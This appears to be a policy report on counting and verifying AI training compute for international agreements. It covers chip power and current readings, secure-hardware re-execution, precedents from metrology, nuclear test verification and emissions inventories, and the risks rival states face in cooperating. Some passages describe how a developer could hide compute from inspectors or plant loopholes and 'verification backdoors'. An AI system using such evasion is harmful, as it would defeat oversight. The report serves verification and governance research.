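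One proposal for protecting whistleblowers is to have all relevant employees regularly spend the same amount of time in an office that the inspectors control, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. Rewards would be paid only for reports that inspectors could confirm independently, to discourage false ones. Whistleblowing does little to catch honest mistakes that nobody has noticed. It can also fail if a company restricts what each person knows and the few who know everything stay loyal.

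### Confirming a count without seeing the model

Several recent proposals aim to check a count while keeping the model, its data and its code secret. The simplest rely on readings from the chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate utilisation from a chip's clock speed and how busy its matrix-multiplication circuits are. The method works at any numerical precision and needs no access to the model's code. It could supply the independent utilisation figure that the hardware-based estimate lacks, although an inspector would still have to subtract recomputation. But the developer controls the chips that produce the readings, so the method suits a cloud company monitoring its own machines better than an inspector who suspects the developer.

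An external power meter avoids that problem. But the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. The same power reading is therefore consistent with many different counts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a reading could fail to rule out, using measurements on A100 chips. In the worst case it was 1.16 times what the machine could have done at full speed in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format.)

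This is a cautious upper limit, since it assumes that every unknown favours the cheat at once. With further checks, such as re-running the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. Model M's cluster could have performed 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed during the 20 days of pre-training, and 5.9% of that is about 10²⁵, the European threshold. The percentage would differ on other chips, but the example suggests that power readings could help rule out a large hidden run but couldn't confirm a total to within a few per cent.

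Electrical measurements may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to one H200 chip while it ran a small model. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so that anything else would raise an alarm. The detector found all 188 periods of training mixed into ordinary use of the model and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

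One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a cluster of 50,000 chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips or monitor only a sample. The method also depends on a complete recording of the permitted work that the operator hasn't tampered with. Without one, the detector can raise constant alarms or, worse, miss training without any sign of a fault.

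These measurements test for undeclared work. An inspector can confirm the declared work by repeating parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning that divides the run into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers over some of the training steps. During the run, the developer records hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. A checker later loads a block into secure hardware, which keeps its contents hidden, and confirms the hashes. The hardware then repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update, and checks that the results match the original run's within a small tolerance.

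If enough randomly chosen blocks pass, the developer very probably carried out the steps it recorded. The inspector can then confirm the line for that activity, because the number of operations in a block is easy to calculate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a related use of secure hardware, which is to prove that the model a developer trained is the one it later tested and released. It estimates that this was one to four years from being practical and leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

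Cryptographic proofs could eventually allow some of the same checks without secure hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) covers the use of a finished model but not its training. For Model M, such a proof might help confirm which teacher wrote the text, but it wouldn't show how many tokens the developer discarded.

An inspector needs both kinds of evidence, because re-running blocks can't reveal work the developer never recorded, and power readings can't show which training run used the electricity. Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually combine several largely independent methods, so that a developer would have to defeat all of them. They warn that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation.

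Most discrepancies will have more than one possible explanation. Baker and colleagues would start by requesting clarification. Arms-control experts have recommended standing commissions of specialists to handle such requests. If the answer didn't resolve the discrepancy, inspectors would examine that activity or data centre more intensively than would be feasible everywhere. With an itemised account, the first request can be about a single line, such as the 28 days of cluster time that Model M's developer used to generate text.

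## How states have agreed on measurements before, and the steps for training compute

An authority can settle a question about an entry in a developer's compute account only if both define and measure that entry in the same way. If they are in different countries, their governments first have to agree on the definition and the method of measurement. Governments have made such agreements for weights and lengths, the size of nuclear tests, and greenhouse gas emissions.

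### The Metre Convention

On 20 May 1875, representatives of seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention in Paris. The American government's copy of the treaty, *Convention-Weights and Measures*, names both France and Germany, which had been at war until 1871. The United States and Russia also signed, and China joined in 1977. The treaty founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials) and, according to the BIPM, gave governments a permanent structure for acting together on units of measurement.

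The members of the Metre Convention agreed on what a metre and a kilogram were, without requiring anyone to use them. The United States ratified the treaty in 1878 and has never made metric units compulsory in everyday life. A compute convention could work the same way, with common definitions and separate national thresholds.

In 1999 the CIPM, the committee that supervises the BIPM, added an arrangement between national metrology institutes, the laboratories that maintain each country's measurement standards. Participating institutes recognise one another's calibration certificates. The arrangement also aims to give governments a secure technical foundation for agreements on trade and regulation, according to the BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023). The American institute is NIST, the Chinese one is NIM, and Russia has several, including VNIIM in St Petersburg.

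The institutes check one another's accuracy by comparing their measurements. By 2016 they had registered almost 1,400 comparisons, according to the CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), which called the arrangement a great success but noted how much work it took to run. The most important comparisons are called key comparisons.

### How a key comparison works

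The BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out how institutes compare their measurements. A committee of specialists chooses a quantity, such as mass, and appoints one institute as the pilot to run the comparison. The pilot writes a protocol that describes the object, the quantity to measure and the sources of error that every institute must evaluate. The protocol doesn't prescribe how to measure, because the purpose is to compare what the institutes actually do.

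The pilot then sends one object, such as a one-kilogram weight, from institute to institute. Each institute measures it independently and reports a value with its uncertainty within six weeks. The pilot treats a value without an uncertainty as incomplete and leaves it out of the draft report. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal the anomaly's size or direction. If the institute finds no error, the result stands.

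The pilot calculates a reference value from the results, using a method that the participants normally agree on in advance. It then reports how far each institute's result is from that value, with an uncertainty at the 95% level. Suppose the reference value is 1 kilogram plus 20 micrograms and one institute reported 1 kilogram plus 50 micrograms, a difference of 30 micrograms. If the uncertainty of that difference is 40 micrograms, the institute's result is consistent with the others. If the uncertainty is 20 micrograms, the institute has probably overstated its accuracy.

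Only the participants see the first draft. They can correct typing errors, but an institute can't withdraw a poor result unless the cause lay outside the institute, for instance in a damaged weight. The final report is public and names every participant. An institute whose result contradicts its published capabilities must then resolve the problem. If its regional organisation's plan of action hasn't solved the problem within six months, the organisation must ask for the affected entries in the BIPM's database to be greyed out.

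Most of this would suit training compute, especially the independent work, the requirement to state uncertainties and the ban on withdrawing results. But a weight has a mass whether or not anyone measures it, whereas the number of operations in a training run depends on which operations the definition includes. *BARTER* (2026), a paper on training image models, counts only convolutions and matrix multiplications. A researcher who also counted the smaller operations between layers would get a higher but equally valid total.

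An average of the participants' results can therefore be meaningless. If half of them counted rollouts and half didn't, the average would match neither counting rule. The mutual recognition arrangement allows for cases where a reference value isn't appropriate. The BIPM explains that the report then gives the differences between pairs of institutes, and early comparisons of compute totals could do the same.

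An institute can weigh a kilogram again, but most people who want to check a training run have only its records, because the run is already over. Comparisons between institutes are also slow. The weights in a key comparison may circulate for up to eighteen months, and the results normally take about three years. A set of counting rules could be out of date before the institutes had finished comparing how they use it.

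### The Joint Verification Experiment

The dispute over the size of nuclear tests more closely resembled the situation of an inspector and a developer. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for sixteen years, and the public argument was mostly about whether the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough.

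American scientists estimated the yield, the energy that the explosion released, from the seismic waves it sent through the ground:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local rock

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal elsewhere. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

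The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan also transmits waves well. In 1977 an American review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any explosion. Tests near the limit then tended to appear above it. In the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although van der Vink and Paine report that every Soviet test was consistent with a yield of 150 kilotons or less, given the random scatter in the measurements.

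A few Soviet explosions of known yield would have been enough to determine the correction. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data on ratification, but the United States didn't seek ratification, so the exchange didn't happen until June 1988. An inspector who applies one company's utilisation to another company's chips makes the same kind of mistake as applying the Nevada formula to Soviet tests, and a few training runs with known compute totals would likewise correct it.

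The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the yield is calculated from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for seismic estimates. But for a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changed the result by about 50 kilotons.

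In 1987 the two governments decided to try the methods side by side. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the plan, which specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories helped work out in Geneva. Each country would explode one device at its own test site, and both sides would measure its yield. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

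Press reports put the readings from CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, at 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, using the method Washington distrusted, had measured the planned 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. Neither government treated the test as a violation. CORRTEX's stated margin of error was wide enough that a 140-kiloton test could have produced those readings, and a statement of understanding with the treaty excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

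On the day of the second test, the American government declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators then wrote new verification protocols. The Senate consented unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of the experiments for this. It also lists, among the agreed methods, seismic monitoring of all tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

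Van der Vink and Paine give the experiment much less credit. They argue that the delay came mainly from a dispute within the American government over whether to limit testing at all, and that well-calibrated seismic stations would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX. The experiment probably did help, since it gave both sides measurements they had taken together and let their scientists meet. But a government that doesn't want a limit can cite ordinary measurement error as a reason to refuse one. Some American officials described the range of error as room for the Soviet Union to cheat, although an error could just as easily have made a legal test look illegal. A compute convention should therefore state what its permitted error means before anyone submits a total.

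The experiment also shows why participants should agree in advance on what will be published. The United States refused to release the yields of the Soviet test and five earlier ones, even though the Soviet Union had reportedly given permission to publish them. So outside scientists had to test the seismic method on only four explosions whose yields a Soviet journal had printed.

The energy of an explosion is a physical quantity, so the two sides were at least arguing about the same thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that experts can check the physical measurements in nuclear verification against objective standards, but that nothing similar can yet detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. A count of operations is easier to check than a forecast of harm, but no reading from a chip can establish whether the output of a forward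 pass later became training data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states will probably not accept checks as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security is a low priority.

### Greenhouse gas inventories

Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions under guidelines from the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change. Nobody can put a meter on every exhaust pipe, so most of the work is calculation:

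emissions = activity × emission factor

Carbon dioxide emissions from coal can be estimated by multiplying an activity, the tonnes of coal burnt, by a factor, the carbon dioxide from each tonne. Training compute can be estimated the same way, by multiplying the number of tokens by the operations per token.

The guidelines offer three tiers of methods. In Tier 1 a country uses standard factors from the guidelines, in Tier 2 it uses factors for its own fuels and industries, and in Tier 3 it uses detailed models or measurements. Countries are expected to use the higher tiers for their largest sources and may use Tier 1 for small ones. In an itemised account of training compute, the single rough estimate for small activities would correspond to Tier 1.

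*SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding scaling laws, already grades compute figures in a similar way. It separates operation counts that the source reported, counts derived from documented assumptions, stand-ins measured in another unit, and cases with no figure. In one data set, a column labelled as FLOP contained the number of parameters, so the benchmark treated it as a stand-in. A convention could require such a grade for every line.

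A country's greenhouse gas inventory covers its national territory, including offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Fuel for international flights and shipping doesn't fit within that boundary, so countries report it on a separate line outside the national total. Separate reporting also prevents double counting. When a power station burns wood, the carbon dioxide is listed under energy for information only, because the change in the forest's carbon already counts under land use. The separate line for a teacher model's training prevents double counting in the same way.

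*SLDBench v2* counts each training run once, however many checkpoints it produced, to avoid double counting. Anyone who adds up the totals of several models likewise needs to count their shared operations only once.

Greenhouse gas inventories use a check similar to comparing architecture-based and hardware-based estimates of training compute. Countries calculate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel in two ways, using the amount each sector burnt and the national fuel supply. According to the guidelines, the two results will usually be within about 5% of each other, and countries should look into larger gaps.

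Greenhouse gas inventories are the closest precedent, since their national totals also depend on conventions. To add methane to carbon dioxide, countries multiply it by an agreed weight, which has risen from 21 to 28 since the 1990s. The change raised reported totals although the amount of methane was the same, and revising a weight for numerical precision would cause similar jumps in compute totals. But the carbon in a tonne of coal hardly changes over decades, while operations per token can change with each new model design, and utilisation can change with each new generation of software. Scientists can also compare emissions inventories with measurements of the air, whereas unreported operations don't accumulate anywhere they could be measured.

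### An order of work

Based on the precedents above, states could develop a convention in six steps: agree on a shared vocabulary, publish worked examples, do a paper exercise, do a small reference run on different chips, publish the differences, and revise the convention on a schedule. No existing proposal sets out this full sequence, but parts of it have appeared elsewhere. CSET, for instance, has called on standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to start from the tracking systems that large companies already have.

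The institutes have to agree on a vocabulary before they measure anything, because they can't compare rollouts until they agree on whether to include discarded ones. The vocabulary should be written in each participant's language from the start. The Chinese word *suanli*, usually translated as "computing power", normally refers to a speed or a capacity, while the English "compute" can also mean a total. A simple test would be to give engineers in each country short descriptions of thirty activities and see whether they assign each activity to the same line. Where they don't, the definition needs more work.

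Worked examples would then serve the purpose that explosions of known yield should have served in the 1970s. Each would give the raw inputs, every step of the calculation and the answer. Ordinary pre-training needs only one or two examples, so most should cover awkward cases, such as a model with frozen layers, a run that went back to an earlier checkpoint, or ten merged models with a common base.

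### The paper exercise

In the paper exercise, institutes in several countries would count the training compute of the same models from the same documents. At least three institutes should take part, because a gap between two results doesn't show which one is wrong. Under the BIPM's rules this would be a pilot study, a type of comparison meant for new fields. Pilot studies don't go into the BIPM's database of comparisons, so the participants would have to arrange publication themselves.

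The pilot institute would prepare five files. Four describe models whose parameters anyone can download, and one describes an invented model.

| File | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Attention in long contexts, and two published figures for training tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Active parameters, peak speed at 8 bits, examples from another model |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | Operations inherited from Qwen, and distillation |
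| Tülu 405B | Another company's base model, and forward passes by a frozen copy |
| An invented model | Every kind of line, with complete records |

The invented model is needed because no developer has published everything required for the count. Its total should be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations if the compute used to generate a teacher model's text is included, and 9 × 10²⁵ if it is not. Wrongly including or excluding that compute would move the total across the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a calculation error of 5% would not.

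Each file would contain the developer's technical report and the model's configuration, which gives the number and size of its layers. It would also list the tokens and context length for each training stage, the chips used and their hours, the number formats, any published utilisation figure and its type, and anything the developer hasn't disclosed. Participants could use only these files, and they wouldn't discuss them with one another until all had submitted their results.

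In the first of the exercise's two rounds, each institute would count by whatever rules it considers right. In the second, all of them would use the common vocabulary and a single boundary. The reduction in the spread of results between rounds would directly measure what the convention achieves. For DeepSeek's student model, first-round results could range from 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the fine-tuning alone to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with Qwen, R1 and R1's base model included, which is more than 4,000 times as much.

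For each activity, participants would report:

- the line it belongs on, and whether it counts towards the total
- the number of operations, to three significant figures
- the method and every assumed figure
- the uncertainty at the 95% level
- a grade for the evidence, from a figure the developer reported down to none at all
- any instruction that they could read in more than one way

They would then add up the lines. These entries are a shorter version of the form that a developer would complete.

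Success needs a separate standard for each kind of disagreement. The limits below apply to round two.

| What the institutes compare | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| The line for each activity, and whether it counts | The same answer from everyone |
| Lines with complete inputs | Highest figure no more than 5% above the lowest |
| Totals that depend on an assumed figure | Highest no more than 1.3 times the lowest |
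| Stated uncertainties | Large enough to explain the gap between any two institutes |
| The invented model's position relative to 10²⁶ | The same side for everyone |

The 5% limit matches the Frontier Model Forum's allowance for approximations. If one institute left out attention for Llama 3.1 405B and the others included it, its result would fall outside this limit. With the limit of 1.3, each institute's total would lie within the European Commission's 30% margin around any other's. The average gap of 1.4 between Erben and colleagues' two estimates would exceed that limit, but Erben and colleagues had no agreed files to work from.

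For uncertainties, the usual test in metrology applies. If two institutes report x₁ and x₂ with uncertainties U₁ and U₂, their results are consistent when

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ √(U₁² + U₂²)

Suppose one institute estimates DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another at 3.8 × 10²⁴, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 × 10²⁴. The estimates differ by 0.5 × 10²⁴, which exceeds their combined uncertainty of about 0.28 × 10²⁴, so at least one institute has understated its uncertainty, even though the totals differ by a factor of only 1.15. The formula assumes independent errors. Institutes that work from the same file share some errors, so their totals should agree even more closely.

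A failure would also show what to fix. If institutes put the same activity on different lines, a definition is unclear. If they get different answers from complete inputs, the worked examples are inadequate. If their totals differ only where they had to assume a figure, the rules are probably sound and developers need to disclose more.

If a developer's report gives the wrong number of tokens, every institute that calculates from it will get the same wrong total, so matching results wouldn't prove that the total is correct.

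### A reference run on different chips

To test measurements against something known, each institute would train the same small model on chips it already has, so no hardware would need to cross a border. One might use Nvidia's H100, another Huawei's Ascend 910C and a third Google's TPUs. A suitable model would have a billion parameters, a width of 2,048 and a context of 2,048 tokens. With 20 billion training tokens, the simple formula gives

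6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Because the context length equals the width, attention adds a twelfth, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. On H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would take about 91 chip-hours and cost less than $200 at $2 per chip-hour.

Everyone would know the total before starting, so the exercise would test whether an observer with only the chip-hours and hardware readings could recover it. The institutes should run the training twice, with and without full recomputation, and the readings should give about 1.7 × 10²⁰ and 1.3 × 10²⁰. A reasonable target is an error of at most 10% on every type of chip, about the median error of the estimator in *FLOP around and find out*. Different chips round numbers differently, so the finished models wouldn't be identical, but similar losses would confirm that the institutes had trained in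 the same way.

A run of ninety chip-hours can't reproduce the failures and restarts of a large cluster. If it went well, a longer run with deliberate interruptions would be the natural next step.

### Publishing the differences and revising the rules

The participants would then publish every result, including the poor ones, with the institute's name beside it. The BIPM's sequence of drafts would work because it lets institutes correct a misprint but not drop a result. The BIPM's *CCM KC Report Template* recommends a simple chart of each institute's difference from the reference value, with a bar for the uncertainty. If the bar reaches the line at zero, the institute's result is probably as accurate as it claimed. For the reference run, that line would represent the known total.

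Rules for training compute need revision more often than rules for mass. Definitions could stay fixed for three years at a time, while the parts that depend on current chips and training methods would need yearly review. The Wassenaar states kept their first formula for computer performance after it had become misleading. Setting a fixed date for the next review would make such delays less likely.

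After each revision of the convention, new totals would not be comparable with old ones. When the methods for greenhouse gas inventories change, countries recalculate earlier years using the new method. Developers could do the same for their models if they had itemised the compute, as long as the new rules only changed which items count. If the rules split an item in two, the developer would need its logs to recalculate the total, so a convention should specify how long to keep them.

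### Current work by standards bodies

No standards body or AI measurement network appears to have begun work on a standard for counting training compute, though several work on related questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia are not members. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network works on testing finished systems. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) is meant for third-party evaluators, and NIST (2026) reports that its December meeting included talks on automated evaluations.

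In the United States, NIST also runs a consortium with companies and other organisations. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium will now concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. The article describes task groups on testing, evaluation and risk labelling.

A Chinese guideline on AI metrology may be slightly closer to the subject of training compute. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) reported that China's market regulator and planning commission issued it in May 2026. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026), the guideline calls for the ability to measure algorithms and models, the efficiency of computing power, and the quality of data. A hardware-based estimate of training compute needs efficiency for its utilisation figure,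 but measuring efficiency doesn't count the operations used to train a model.

American, Chinese and Russian institutes already belong to the BIPM's forum on metrology and digitalisation. *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)* (Rourke, 2026) lists NIST, NIM and Russia's RCAM-Rostest among the members. The forum's task group on safe and trustworthy AI met three times between March and June 2026 (BIPM, *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI*). The programme in *AI in a metrological context* (BIPM, 2026) shows that a workshop session in March on measuring AI systems covered conformity assessment, the certification of safety-relevant applications, and metrics and data for testing. A pilot study on training compute would be new work for the group but would not require a new organisation.

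## Whether rival states could write the standard together at low risk

Laboratories from the United States, China and Russia already meet in the BIPM's forum, so a joint study of training compute could start there. Each government would first want to know what a rival could gain from it. That depends heavily on whether the participants only write rules or also exchange accounts of real models.

### Four risks of working with a rival

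Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint research on AI safety could harm a country that takes part:

- The research could make AI systems more capable everywhere.
- It could improve a rival's systems more than the country's own.
- It could reveal sensitive information about strategic technology.
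- It could give a rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They applied these criteria to four kinds of work. They found that rivals could more easily share protocols (including standards and codes of practice) and methods for verifying claims about AI systems than infrastructure or joint testing of models. Testing can involve techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own models. A computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous system.

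Counting rules are a protocol, and checking a declared total is verification, so writing the standard falls within the two easier areas. Bucknall and colleagues write that developing ways to attest how much compute a training run used "likely does not bear on frontier AI capabilities". But that is one sentence in a survey of many topics. They didn't examine counting rules in detail, and they left the benefits of cooperation to later work.

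### Writing the rules

A rule for counting rollouts doesn't make anyone's model better. Negotiators would need examples to test their wording, but they could take some from published reports, such as those on Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and invent the rest. Rivals would then learn nothing that wasn't already public. American export controls generally don't cover published information, so American participants would have less trouble with licences.

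Some information could still leak through the drafting. If one delegation argued for days about how to count an unusual way of merging models, the others might guess that its companies were using it. A neutral secretariat could reduce this risk by collecting difficult cases from all sides and circulating them without saying who submitted them.

Bucknall and colleagues warn of deliberate damage through "verification backdoors", hidden flaws in a checking tool that let a state appear to comply when it doesn't. The equivalent in a written rule is a loophole. A delegation could propose a harmless-looking exemption, such as Erben and colleagues' rule for models built from other models' parameters, knowing that its own companies could use it to leave out most of their operations. For software, Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Similarly,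 the participants could publish a draft of the rules before adopting it and pay outsiders to find the lowest total for Model M that the wording allows.

Rival governments do not need to draft the standard together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which parties carry out a joint activity, from coordination, in which they pursue a common goal separately. Two governments that separately adopted the same text would only be coordinating. One government could also publish its method and let others copy it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because each country was safer if the other's weapons had them. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A counting rule is simpler still, and the European Commission has already published one.

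The reference run on different chips is somewhat riskier. Readings from the Ascend 910C would show how efficiently Huawei's software trains a model, which a Chinese institute might prefer to keep private. American officials might object if the other participants helped to explain a poor result. The institutes could publish only the totals they recovered, without speeds, but outsiders would then find it harder to see why a method had worked on one chip and failed on another. The paper exercise avoids these problems, which is a good reason to do it first.

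### Exchanging real accounts

A rival can learn little about a model from a single compute total. A rival that knew only that Model M's pre-training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations might assume 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. Using the rule of six, it would then infer that the model had about 700 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. The actual figures are 250 billion and 40 trillion.

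An itemised account reveals far more, including some things the developer never wrote down. The table shows what a rival could calculate from Model M's account.

| Entries in the account | What a rival could calculate | For Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and tokens for pre-training | Active parameters | 250 billion |
| Operations, chip-hours and peak speed | Utilisation | 35% |
| Operations and tokens for the teacher's text | The teacher's active parameters | 600 billion |
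| Operations for rollouts and for training on them | Roughly what share of rollouts the developer used | All of them |
| Total chip-hours and the length of the project | Size of the cluster | About 50,000 chips |

The entry for the teacher model's training could also reveal that the developer has a larger model it has never released. Together, these entries show much of a company's method, its engineering skill and how soon it could train something bigger. Exchanging full accounts is therefore not low-risk on the second and third criteria.

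American export controls make an honest exchange even less likely. In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Chinese developer that accurately reported its chips, their number and their owner could show US officials which source of supply to close next. Even a report without chip details would help them judge whether the controls were working.

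A treaty can limit what each side learns about the other. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was agreed in advance. Governments could agree to exchange compute totals only in bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and keep the detailed accounts within their own countries. Each national authority would check its own companies' accounts by the common rules and issue a certificate that the others would accept, much as metrology institutes recognise one another's calibration certificates.

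A certificate is only as reliable as the authority that issues it, and a rival government has more reason to protect its companies with a false count than a metrology institute has to misreport a weight. Checking the certificate would require inspectors or devices in the other country's data centres. Bucknall and colleagues note that inspectors there could learn about security systems and hardware unrelated to the count, and that building checks into chips could require detailed knowledge of how those chips work. They mention proposals that would work on any chip and so avoid part of this problem, but these methods are still at an early stage.

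### Rules that lower a country's own count

Bucknall and colleagues cite earlier cases in which governments and companies used international standard-setting to advance their own interests. In their main example, Chinese organisations pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union. A World Trade Organization rule that favours international standards over national ones then helped justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception. Still, disputes over wording are likely wherever a rule would systematically lower one country's compute totals.

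Rival states might disagree about how to count operations at different numerical precisions. If a convention weighted operations by their number of bits, a developer training at 16 bits on Huawei's 910C would report twice as much compute as one training a similar model at 8 bits, and four times as much as one using the fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newest chips. China therefore has an interest in counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, while American companies might come to prefer weighting. Equal counting is also the better rule on technical grounds, at least down to 8 bits.

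Rival states will find it harder to agree on how to count distillation, the training of a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, because Americans have accused Chinese companies of doing it illicitly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that in a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, likewise accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. An American delegation might therefore want a student's total to include its teacher's training compute, which would add the operations used to train an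 American model to a Chinese company's count.

Full attribution would hurt American developers too, because they distil their own large models. Counting only the generation of the text, as the European Commission does, would hardly affect anyone. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 5,000 generated tokens, and the model had 250 billion active parameters, generating them all took

2 × (250 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶ × 5,000) = 4 × 10²² FLOP

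That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the number itself is not much of an obstacle. Naming the teacher is a bigger one, because a company that had used another developer's model without permission would have to admit it on an official form. A convention could let companies name the teacher only to their own government and report it abroad as "another developer's model", with the number of tokens. That would preserve the count but lose some of the information that makes the flag useful.

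An itemised account makes these disputes somewhat less contentious, because the delegations only have to agree on what belongs on each line. They could still seek definitions that favour their own companies. For example, a company whose total excludes abandoned runs would gain from a broad definition of "abandoned", and its government might defend one.

### False confidence and the fear of limits

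A common format can make a figure look more reliable than it is. If two governments announce models trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, counted by the same edition of the same rules, most people will conclude that the models are comparable and the figures true. But the models may not be comparable, because one developer had better methods, and a figure may be false, because a developer left a month of work out of its count. Agreed rules remove honest disagreement about what to count, so readers may be less suspicious of the figures.

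Stating the uncertainty and a grade for the evidence beside each total would help careful readers, but newspapers and ministers would probably leave both out. They might be more likely to keep a clear label on totals that nobody outside the company has checked, and the convention should require one. The risk of misleading a government is lowest while the participants count compute only for published or hypothetical models, since no government would base a security decision on those totals.

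A more political, and understandable, objection is that counting compute is the first step towards limiting it. Both opponents and supporters of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty understood that better measurement would make the limit easier to ratify. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for such a count in order to enforce a ceiling on training runs. A government that rejects any ceiling might reasonably prefer that nobody develop the means to enforce one.

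China has a similar worry. If a later American administration revived the AI Diffusion Framework's export rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a counting standard that a Chinese institute had helped write would make those rules easier to apply.

### Whether compute is still worth counting

Work on a shared standard would be wasted if training compute were no longer a useful indicator of a model's capabilities or risks. In an early critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds, as governments had set them, were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Newer small models were already outperforming much larger old ones, and developers could also improve a model after pre-training or by having it use more compute for each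 answer.

Later evidence has mostly supported her. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train, less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives V3 a score of 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and Llama 51.1%, yet the European threshold covers only Llama.

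In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI (2025) estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that spending money on reinforcement learning improved its models more than spending it on pre-training a larger one. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) describes another way to save operations, which is to train a student model on only the opening part of its answers.

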